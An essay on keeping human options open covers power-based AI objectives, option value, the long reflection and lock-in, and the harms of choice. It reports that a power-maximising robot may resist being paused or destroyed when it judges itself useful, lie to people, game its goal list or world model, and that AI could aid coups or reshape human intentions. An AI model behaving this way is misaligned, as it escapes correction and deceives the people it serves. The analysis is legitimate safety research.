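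A robot's commitments raise a person's power because the person can plan around them. Someone who knows that a green button makes the robot bring coffee can get coffee when they want it, but they can't if the robot might respond to the button in any way. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action, the robot can do no better than commit in advance to what it would have done anyway. If it could label only a few buttons, it would try to pick behaviours that together served as many of the person's possible goals as it could.

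### Pausing, removal and deception

A robot that scores actions by human power has a reason to let people switch it off, since that gives them another option. But it also has a reason to stay on if people can do more with its help. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person has y bits of power while the robot works and x bits while it doesn't. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it, and each enabled button gives the person 1 extra bit.

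In the paper's numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. An enabled pause button adds 1 bit at all times, but the person loses 10 bits while the robot is paused. The robot leaves the button enabled only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. Use of the destroy button would make the 10-bit loss permanent, so the robot requires a much lower chance of use. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 for the robot, the paper's approximate formula implies that the robot would enable this button only if the chance of its use at each step were below about 1 in 1,000.

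The robot would leave people an off switch mainly when they were unlikely to use it, which is a serious weakness in a safety proposal. The more useful the robot estimates itself to be, the stronger its reason to stay on, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness would be harder to pause when people had good reason to pause it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume there is a small chance that it will break down or start working against human power. They expect this to discourage it from making people dependent on it, but they don't calculate how it would affect the buttons.

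They also list several behaviours that they expect but have not formally analysed. The robot would usually follow social norms, since people can attain more when others behave predictably. It would give someone a dangerous tool only if it expected them not to hurt themselves with it. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

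The most worrying failure is deception. Suppose two neighbours would each help build a flood wall only if they believed the other would. The robot could increase what both can attain by falsely telling each that the other has agreed. The measure does not penalise the lie itself. Heitzig and Potham propose adding a penalty when people's beliefs about each other differ from the robot's own model, and they call for independent researchers to look for further failures.

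### Dependence on the goals and on the model of the person

All these results depend on the list of possible goals. Dividing a goal into many small variants raises power without giving anyone a new ability, as in the earlier example of Guarded. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest a version that counts every state in the world model as a possible goal, so nobody has to write a list.

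That remedy brings back the problem of the useless switches. With seven switches and three moves, a person can reach 64 arrangements of the first panel. If each arrangement is a goal, the panel gives 6 bits of power (ignoring discounting). The second panel has only five states, the starting state and the four things the person might want, so it gives about 2.3 bits. The robot would then choose the switches, as it would if it maximised empowerment. A goal-based measure avoids this problem only if somebody has already decided what people might plausibly want, but the measure was designed to minimise such judgments.

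An AI system that influenced the list of goals could also raise its score by changing the goals instead of helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say a robot maximising this kind of power can game the choice of goals, and they announce a separate manuscript on this failure and a possible fix. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could similarly favour inaccuracies in the world model that make people look more capable than they are.

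The model of human behaviour has just as much influence. Suppose a person's β is 3 but the robot assumes it is 2. The robot would offer about 6 options when 19 would be best, and the person would have 1.9 bits of power instead of 2.4. A robot that underestimates people's competence would therefore restrict their choices and score the restriction as an improvement. But if people's reliability varies with their circumstances, the robot has a reason to create circumstances in which they think clearly.

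In the 2025 version of this model, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not explicitly ruled out. They say this assumption is unrealistic and that they included it to give the robot a reason to make commitments. This is a sensible way to design incentives, but it makes the resulting number harder to interpret as a measure of how much power someone has. The 2026 version drops the worst-case assumption from its main formulas.

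The measure also takes a lot of computation, and working backwards from every final state is feasible only in a small model. For larger models, the 2025 paper proposes learning in two stages. The robot first learns how people with each possible goal would behave, and then learns its own behaviour together with estimates of people's power. Heitzig and Potham expected the first stage to work reliably but were less sure about the second, because what people can attain and what the robot does depend on each other. The key-and-door experiment used a simple form of this method, with tables instead of neural networks. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham were planning a follow-up paper on estimating power in models too large for an exact calculation.

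### Training an assistant for one user

Experiments with language models have used empowerment, the older measure, in a much simplified form. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. A common complaint is that such assistants write too much. The programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to repair the part the assistant guessed wrong.

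Their method trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each length of continuation is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. A predictable action carries little information about the future, so it adds little to the programmer's empowerment. If the assistant writes the predictable text, the programmer's next action is more likely to matter.

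Ellis and colleagues first tested this on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. On average, their assistants raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% over a baseline trained to imitate human text. Brevity alone does not explain the gain, because the trained baselines included assistants that had learned to make short suggestions of a fixed length.

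They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each tried the new assistant and an untrained model on a Python problem. The untrained model's suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Participants accepted about 8% of its suggestions, compared with 6% of the untrained model's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. A smaller majority, 61%, found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

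These results are encouraging for coding tools, but they are weak evidence about empowerment. The new assistant made fewer suggestions than the other (about 208 per person, compared with about 333), and they were roughly half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less, and the human study had no comparison with an assistant trained only to be brief. The threshold for predictable text also differed between the studies. In the simulation, the assistant learned from continuations with a probability of at least 80%, but in the human study the minimum was about 6%, which includes a good deal of text that few people would call predictable.

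More importantly, the method only estimates how predictable the next piece of text is. This gives a rough upper limit on the programmer's empowerment at that point, but doesn't calculate what the programmer could achieve. A predictable line of code can still involve a decision the programmer would want to make, such as whether to store users' passwords in the usual insecure way. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming, where each problem has a clear right answer and the assistant has one user to consider. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that, in simulations with a bystander, assistants that maximised their user's empowerment often reduced the bystander's.

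## Why keep options open instead of aiming at one good outcome?

The case for keeping options open starts from doubt that anybody knows what the best future looks like. Anyone who did know could aim for that future directly, so they would have little reason to want a robot that maximised human power. Such a robot would keep many goals within people's reach without judging which were worth pursuing.

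People have often been wrong about moral questions they felt sure of. In an interview quoted in Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), William MacAskill mentions Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, because he believed that some people could not live well without it. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill remarks that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described scores of utopias that now look like dystopias, and he infers that our own would probably horrify our descendants. This assumes that later generations will judge better than we do, not just differently. But even if there is no moral progress, many of these confident people must have been wrong, since they contradicted one another.

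Such mistakes matter most when nobody can undo them. A society can repeal a bad law unless it has handed enforcement to AI systems that will never allow the repeal. People may also find it easier to agree on keeping options open than on any single outcome. In the same interview, MacAskill hopes for a goal that "all sorts of different value systems will agree is good".

### What it is worth to decide later

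Economists have worked out how much people gain by postponing a decision they cannot reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea as quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Many economists now call this option value, meaning the expected gain from being able to decide later with better knowledge.

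The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of a forest that farmers could clear for crops. They know roughly what the crops would be worth but don't yet know the value of the forest's plants and animals. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out the option of preserving the forest for now and deciding again when biologists know more. Waiting is at least as good as committing to preserve the forest forever, because people who wait can still preserve it. Including this option therefore weakens the case for clearing the forest now.

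The gain from keeping options open depends on three conditions: people are uncertain how good the outcomes will be, they cannot reverse at least one of the choices, and they will learn more by waiting. In an invented example, Plan A is certain to be worth 100, while Plan B is equally likely to be worth 200 or 20. Nobody can switch plans after starting one. Waiting reveals which value B has but lowers the value of either plan by 10.

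Commit to A = 100

Commit to B = ½ × 200 + ½ × 20 = 110

Wait, then choose = ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 − 10 = 140

On average, waiting yields 30 more than committing to B, because B might be worth only 20, and a person who has waited then gains 80 by choosing A instead. If people already knew that B was worth 200, waiting would lose them 10. If they could start B and swap it for A at no cost once they saw it failing, they would do that and expect 150. If waiting revealed nothing, they would still choose B and expect 100.

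Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Applied to this case, with E for expected value and max for the larger of two values, it is:

Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) = 150 − 110 = 40

Someone who learns the values before choosing can expect 150, compared with 110 for someone who must choose now. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it and choose as before. But the formula leaves out any losses from waiting, so waiting is worthwhile here only if those losses are less than 40.

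People who disagree about the plans can still agree to wait. Suppose Mei thinks B has only a 20% chance of being worth 200, and Omar thinks it has an 80% chance. If they had to commit today, Mei would choose A because she expects B to be worth only 56, and Omar would choose B because he expects it to be worth 164. But waiting is worth 110 to Mei and 170 to Omar, so both prefer it, as would anyone who puts the chance between 10% and 87.5%. Someone whose estimate is outside that range would rather commit at once, so this argument won't persuade the people who are most convinced of their own plan. Mei and Omar also disagree only about a fact that waiting will settle. People who want different things may still disagree when they know all the facts, and will agree to wait only if they expect a fair say later.

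People don't always learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided about development. That assumption is reasonable for a forest that biologists are studying anyway. It is less realistic for a new form of government, because people may learn how it works only by living under it. If nobody can discover the value of an option without trying it, a small, reversible trial is better than waiting.

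The evidence may also be wrong. If it identified B's value correctly 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 122. Waiting beats committing to B only if the evidence is right more than two thirds of the time. This is a problem for questions about what is ultimately good, because nobody can check the answers afterwards to see how reliable the evidence was.

*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies option value to uncertainty about future preferences, which is closer to moral uncertainty and resembles Kreps's preference for flexibility. It concludes that this uncertainty can be a strong reason to conserve, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as discounting future benefits less.

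The importance of option value varies a great deal in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, 158 people implicitly valued another year to learn at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers to the future of civilisation, where nobody has measured any of the inputs.

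### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill's viatopia is a society that can use its options well. The name means "by way of this place", since society would pass through it on the way to a near-best future. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what career they want but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb a hill to see where they are.

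MacAskill contrasts this approach with solving the most urgent problems one by one, without a picture of the ideal society. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls that method protopianism, and the philosopher Karl Popper called it piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but thinks that superintelligence will raise too many urgent problems at once. People will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and better coordinated. They can't set priorities without some idea of where they want to be afterwards.

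Part of MacAskill's answer adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, which help them whatever future their members are aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. A wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and decisions should reflect what people value. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

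He calls the list provisional. Its items can conflict, since technological capability also helps people with terrible aims, and stability makes some futures harder to reach. A viatopia would therefore have enough options, rather than as many as possible, and people who could choose among them sensibly.

Two of the invented futures show how this can change a ranking. Guarded has higher average welfare than Open, 9 against 6, if those scores are certain. Suppose instead that either hedonism or an objective-list theory is right, with equal probability. Lives in Guarded are worth 9 if hedonism is right, but 4 if the objective-list theory is right, because people there decide so little. Lives in Open are worth 6 on either theory. Committing to Guarded then gives an expected welfare of 6.5. If people in Open spent the first tenth of the future finding out which theory was right, they could then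 move to Guarded if it was better, or stay in Open if it wasn't. Their expected welfare would be 7.5 for the remaining nine tenths, and 7.35 overall. This works only if people can move from Open to Guarded. If they can't, Open is worth 6 and committing to Guarded is better.

The best-known design for a viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Ord describes three stages in his book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keeps it there, which he calls existential security. People then take their time to work out what they want, and only afterwards act on a grand scale. Ord suggests that the reflection might last centuries or more. MacAskill has spoken of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years.

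### How options might close

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill illustrates how a ruler might outlast death. He imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also choose the values of the people they rule. If most new minds are AI systems, their designers can decide what those systems prefer. A dictatorship could then have citizens who sincerely support it, so it would not need secret police.

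Options could close in a free society too. Parents and companies might design minds that share the prevailing moral views, which would remove the disagreement between generations that moral progress may depend on. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could prove their devotion by making their faith immune to evidence, and others might feel pressure to do the same.

Institutions run by AI could be even more durable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain that digital error correction could preserve an exact record of an institution's goals for millions of years or more. The institution could check later systems against the original. It could also brief several fresh copies of the original in different ways and have them settle hard questions together. It could shield its systems from arguments that might change their minds, even if that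 meant an end to philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless it met an alien civilisation. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would initially support the institution.

Historical evidence is mixed on how much difference it would make if people no longer died. Finnveden and colleagues report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing, so longer lives alone would not make most dictatorships permanent. Lock-in does become more likely over time, however. If a society has a 0.1% chance each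 year of entering a state that it will never leave, the chance that it has done so passes 99% within 5,000 years.

Claims on space could close off options without any change in government. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Other star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely, and the rules in force when they were claimed would determine who owned almost everything.

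Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) collects proposals for preventing or postponing such events. A small group could use AI to seize power if the systems were loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or if nobody else had access to the most capable ones. MacAskill therefore suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and having armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Another proposal is to pass laws that make any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. He warns that nobody has examined these ideas in depth and that many may prove misguided or even harmful.

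He also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If AI thinks much faster than people, the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years.

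An expiry date suits questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. But it protects options only if people are still free to refuse renewal when the date comes. An interim body that controlled the most capable AI might by then be able to decide on renewal itself. Intelsat's members never faced that problem, because running satellites did not give it that kind of power.

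### Options as an end in themselves

In the argument so far, options matter as a means to a good outcome. Once people know which plan is best and can carry it out, the argument gives them no reason to keep the other plan available. It therefore implies that people should close most of their options at the end of a long reflection.

Carter holds that freedom also has value simply as freedom, so on that view something would still be lost. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects this, arguing that people need freedom to do valuable things but that freedom adds no value of its own. An option to do something worthless would then be worthless too, however many other options a person had.

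Suppose everybody learns that plan B is worth 200, and that keeping plan A available would reduce that value by 5. Anyone who values options only as a means to a good outcome should give up plan A. Someone who values options in themselves might keep it, but would have to say how much an unused plan is worth.

Other views fall in between. Making one's own choices may be part of a good life, in which case an adequate measure of welfare already includes it. Or people may be entitled to choose, so that anyone who takes an option away wrongs them even if they end up no worse off. That entitlement wouldn't require anyone to create as many options as possible, so it gives little support to having an AI system maximise a measure of options.

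Couples marry and countries adopt constitutions partly to rule some options out. A machine that maximised options for their own sake would have a reason to discourage these commitments, while one that treated options as a means to other ends could help people make them once they knew enough to decide.

### Who will do the choosing?

If options are valuable as a means, their value depends on who will use them. A common argument for preventing human extinction says that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should make sure humanity survives for now, because later generations can still end civilisation if it turns out badly, whereas extinction is irreversible. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that a civilisation in which things had gone terribly wrong would probably have nobody both willing and able to end it. It quotes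 Lukas Gloor, who says that careful and altruistic descendants would be in charge mainly in futures that had already avoided most of the danger. This particularly worries people with suffering-focused views, who care most about the worst futures.

In the worked case, suppose that whoever holds power after the wait always picks the worse plan, choosing A when B is worth 200 and B when it is worth 20. The result averages 60, or 50 after subtracting the 10 lost by waiting. If the chance of such a chooser is q, waiting is worth 140 − 90q, which is more than the 110 from committing to B only if q is below one third. Waiting can also be worse than committing without any ill will, since it would be worth only 95 if the chooser tossed a coin.

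The value of waiting also depends on whether bad choosers are more likely to be in charge when B is bad. Suppose half of the possible choosers are careful, and the rest would go ahead with B whatever the evidence, perhaps because they profit from it. If careful choosers are equally likely to be in charge whether B is good or bad, waiting is worth 120 and still beats committing. If they are in charge only when B is good, everybody in charge chooses B, and waiting is worth 100. Careful choosers are just as common in this second case, but their care makes no difference because they would choose B anyway. Gloor fears this second case in the long-run future.

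Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply similar reasoning to the option of not colonising space. Later generations would use that option well only if they had good values, understood what colonisation would be like, and could coordinate to stay at home despite the economic rewards of leaving. People who met all these conditions would probably colonise space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not choose to stay. In a model where the future's value has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that this option adds 0.07. The inputs are guesses, but the result suggests a modest but not negligible benefit.

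The invented future Concentrated is an extreme case because the value of its options depends almost entirely on one person. MacAskill expects people who become dictators to be sadistic or narcissistic more often than average.

The objection is strongest against efforts to prevent extinction, because these preserve bad futures as well as good ones. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that the title makes the point sound broader than it is. Work to prevent autocracy or improve public debate also keeps options open, and it makes careful choosers more likely. In the worked case, cutting the chance of a bad chooser from 40% to 20% raises the value of waiting from 104 to 122, enough to make waiting better than committing. MacAskill's viatopia includes reflection and good collective decisions for this reason.

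Committing early to one outcome doesn't remove the risk of bad decision-makers either. If cruel or careless people come to power later, they can abandon any plan that doesn't bind them. A commitment strong enough to bind them would also bind people who had found a good reason to change it, and the people making the commitment today could themselves be cruel or careless. Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because later generations will know more. He denies only that it settles the matter for someone who thinks preventing suffering is probably what matters most.

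### What waiting costs

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If advanced AI could cure fatal diseases, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming during the wait may also be irreversible.

A catastrophe could also strike during the wait. Suppose that waiting in the worked case carries a chance r of losing everything before the choice, and that committing now would avoid this risk. Waiting is then worth (1 − r) × 150 − 10, which exceeds 110 only if r is below 20%. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk would pass 20% in 23 years. To stay below 20% over 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 45,000, which is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection.

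Stocker doubts that people could reach such security without making many of the decisions they meant to leave for the long reflection. For example, they might need a world government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and might want to enhance their own intelligence to reflect well. He also expects somebody to break the agreement. A group that thinks its rivals will settle space has a reason to go first, and perhaps only an authoritarian government could stop it. Even if everyone cooperated, some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people at least as distant from them as we are from the builders of the pyramids.

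In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson adds that small, ordinary changes often build up within a few decades into something people could reverse only with enormous effort. A government would have to intrude far more deeply to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war. People who grew up in a static world like this might come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end it, the attempt to avoid lock-in might make that world permanent.

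Ord's proposal is more modest than the one Hanson attacks. Ord guesses that humanity could reach existential security with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Stocker also considers whether powerful computers could finish the reflection in days, but people would still face dangerous decisions while building them. The forum entry *Long reflection* raises the possibility that achieving safety and keeping options open conflict too often to make sense as separate stages.

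Shorter and more selective delays avoid much of this criticism. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important decisions. Deciding who owns distant stars is a good candidate for delay, because nobody can use them yet and little would be lost by waiting. The case for keeping options open is strongest where waiting does little harm and is likely to teach us something, so it supports specific delays much better than a general halt to change.

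Slowing AI itself is more difficult. If the United States slowed down, China could race ahead, and each government might fear that the other would cheat. In Forethought's list of proposals, MacAskill replies that neither would want an economy that doubled in size every six months, and that each could probably detect cheating and respond. Sharing the benefits should also appeal to a country that expects to win, since a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. But some ways to slow down, such as giving one country or project a secure lead, would make it easier for a few people to take control, which could close more options than the delay kept open.

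### Options worth closing

Some options should not stay open. If 100 groups each had a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each had a 1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Finnveden and colleagues note that people with very different aims might want to rule out such weapons permanently.

Closing an option can leave people with more choice in the long run. Each person in Open can attain 16 goals. Suppose leaving one of those goals available creates a 10% chance that somebody will pursue it and destroy everyone's options. Each person would then keep 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 goals on average, while a ban would leave 15 for certain. So someone who favors keeping options open can consistently support the ban, as long as their measure includes future options as well as present ones.

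The same reasoning applies to good institutions. A democracy that its enemies can abolish leaves dictatorship possible, and a dictatorship might close all the other options. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. They also mention a principle from Ord's book, to lock in the minimisation of lock-in. People could then change their laws and values as often as they liked, but could not give anybody the power to stop further changes.

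Somebody still has to decide which sources of change to allow, and enforce that decision with much the same tools a tyrant would use. MacAskill observes that failing to secure one's values can seem reckless when fascists might one day take over, but that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. A rule that protects later choice is easier to defend to people with other values than a rule that protects one side's conclusions. It is still not neutral, because someone who believes that everyone should live permanently under one religious law would lose the future they want, whatever people concluded on later reflection.

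## Can people have more options and live worse lives?

In an invented future called Hazardous, each person can attain 32 goals but has a welfare of only 3. In another, called Guarded, each person can attain 2 goals but has a welfare of 9. Any measure that only counts options ranks Hazardous higher, though most people would probably rather live in Guarded.

If welfare and power simply add up, someone who prefers Hazardous must value each bit of power at more than 1.5 points of welfare, since Hazardous has four more bits and six fewer points. They also have to explain who benefits from the extra bits, because if the welfare scores already include whatever people gain from making their own choices, those bits add value without making anyone's life better.

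Someone who prefers Guarded can still value options. But they have to accept that a person who could attain 32 goals can lose 30 of them and have no grounds for complaint, as long as their life goes better. They also have to expect the good life to last, because people with two options can do very little if whoever looks after them stops doing so.

People in Hazardous don't use their options to live better. Either none of the 32 goals is a good life, or something about having the options makes people worse off or stops them from choosing well. Weighting each goal by its worth would deal with the first problem. The second is harder to deal with, because even a valuable option can then do harm.

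### How an extra option can do harm

In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejects the common argument that an extra option can't hurt anyone because a person who doesn't want it can ignore it. According to Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on choice*, he used this point against Rawls, who wanted everyone to have the most extensive basic liberty possible and thought nobody would be worse off for having it, since they could choose not to use it. Dworkin replied that when one person gains a liberty, everyone else gains it too, so someone who chooses not to pollute a river can still be harmed by neighbours who do.

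Options can also harm the person who has them, even if nobody else is involved. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a formula for temptation in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Each option has a value u, which is how good it seems on calm reflection, and a value v, which is how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The value of a set of options is:

Value of a set = highest (u + v) − highest v

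The person picks the option with the highest u + v, but loses something by resisting a more tempting one. Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, and a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 5.

| Set | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Burger only | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | 11 | 5 | 6 |

When both are available, the person still eats the salad, but the effort of resisting the burger lowers the value of the set from 10 to 6. If the burger's v were 8 instead of 5, the person would eat it, and the set would be worth only 4. In Kreps's formula for flexibility, an extra option never lowers the score. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula explains why some people keep no alcohol at home, a choice that would make no sense if more options were always at least as good.

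An options measure that covers a whole lifetime would capture some of these harms. Cigarettes give smokers one more option today but take away later ones by shortening their lives. The measure would still miss the harm to someone who spends every lunchtime resisting a burger, because that person loses no options.

An option can also expose people to pressure. *Choice, pressure and markets in kidneys* (Koplin, 2017) defends the argument that people in financial trouble might be better off if they could not sell a kidney. A tenant who falls behind on the rent today may have to sell some belongings or find more work, but nobody expects them to sell an organ. *I don't care too much for money, money can't buy me lungs* (2010) points out that others hold people accountable for the options they don't take. If the tenant could sell a kidney, a court or a relative might ask why they hadn't. The tenant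 could be worse off than before the option existed, even if they refused to sell.

According to Koplin, supporters of a kidney market argue that it would help people in poverty, who would presumably sell only if they expected to benefit. The medical risk may also be modest. By one estimate, giving up a kidney at 35 adds about as much risk of death as driving 16 miles to work every day. This is a reasonable case for letting willing people sell, but it doesn't address the effect on people who want to keep both kidneys and could no longer refuse by saying that a sale is impossible. Even if a law stopped courts from treating organs as assets, families could still ask them to sell.

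Responsibility can be a burden even when nobody applies pressure. Notes from Pomona College discuss Dworkin's example of parents who can find out whether a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy. Having a child with the condition then becomes more a matter of choice, and other people may hold the parents responsible for it. The parents can't return to the earlier situation by refusing the test, because refusing is also a choice.

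If responsibility makes people regret their decisions, those who avoid deciding should feel less regret. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* combined 59 results from 13 articles on people who avoided decisions, for example by sticking with the status quo or letting somebody else choose. On average, they felt 0.23 standard deviations less regret. This is a small effect, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero, so it may not exist.

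Choosing also takes effort. A menu of 64 dishes gives a diner 6 bits of power, but the diner needs 6 bits of information to single out the best dish. A commenter on *Harmful Options* recommends shortening the list first, which can reduce the information needed here to 2 bits. People can often get the same benefit by asking an expert to pick a few good options, and being able to ask is itself an extra option. But this wouldn't help the parents much, since they would still be responsible for leaving the decision to a doctor.

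Heitzig and Potham's measure of power accounts for the mistakes people make when they have many options. It doesn't account for effort, guilt or pressure unless these change what people manage to attain.

### Does too much choice make people unhappy?

Psychologists use the term "choice overload" when a larger set of options makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. The best-known evidence comes from a study Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

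In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people chose a chocolate from a set of either 6 or 30. Those with 30 options found choosing more enjoyable but also more frustrating, and rated their satisfaction with the chocolate at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12% of those with 30 options accepted, compared with 48% of those with 6.

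Other researchers have often failed to find a similar effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets 34. The mean effect was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 participants at an upscale supermarket in Germany and found no harm from the larger display.

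Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In an experiment by Alexander Chernev, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those who had an ideal chocolate in mind did 0.36 standard deviations better with the larger set, and those who had none did 0.72 worse. Scheibehenne and colleagues found the same pattern across their whole collection of experiments, with experts and people with clear preferences benefiting from more options. They also found that published articles reported more overload than unpublished ones, and that later experiments reported less than earlier ones, which suggests that the first results were partly due to chance.

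Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that determine when a large set of options causes choice overload: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are about what they like, and what they are trying to do. A long list is less of a problem, for example, for someone who is only browsing than for someone who has to buy.

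Newer studies suggest that having too little choice is the more common problem. Reutskaja, Cheek, Iyengar and colleagues (2022), in *Choice deprivation, choice overload, and satisfaction with choices across six nations*, surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about six areas of life. Barry Schwartz, whose book *The Paradox of Choice* made choice overload famous, was a co-author. In most areas and most countries, people usually wanted more choice than they had, and having too little was more closely linked to dissatisfaction than having too much.

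*Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that only Americans commonly said they had too much choice, and that large numbers of them said so only about homes and soft drinks. Russians reported overload 6% of the time and Indians 5%. In an experiment described in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people received 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. Those with several to choose from seemed more likely to do an exercise, and were happier with their decision, than those with only one.

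Choice overload therefore seems real but limited, and most likely when people face unfamiliar options without knowing what they want. That is some reason to worry about a future with many unfamiliar ways to live. However, nearly all the experiments concern small purchases made in a single sitting, whereas someone who spends an unpleasant month choosing a career may benefit from the choice for decades.

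Using surveys from 56 countries, Ronald Inglehart and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the amount of free choice a society allows has a major effect on happiness. But they measured how free people felt, and people can feel free without having many options.

### Learning to want less

People with few options often stop wanting the ones they don't have. Philosophers call preferences that adjust in this way adaptive preferences, and the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen was concerned with a more serious case, in which people who have lived for years in poverty or under someone else's control learn to be content with very little. A survey of their satisfaction could then make a deprived life look like a good one.

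This problem for welfare measures gives the defender of options a reply. People in Guarded might score 9 because they have forgotten there was ever anything to want beyond their two goals. A count of their options would still be two, however they felt. Similarly, Costella's Bob has lost the option of medicine even if he has come to prefer farming.

But some adaptation is healthy. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love chess has adjusted well, and it would be insulting to discount their happiness. An observer would have to know how the change came about to tell this case from Bob's.

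AI could cause such changes on a large scale. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, challenge the common view that an AI system is safe if it does what people intend. A system can satisfy people's intentions by solving their problems or by making their intentions simpler and easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues argue that changing the intentions will often be easier, so a capable system will tend to do that even if it never seeks power for itself.

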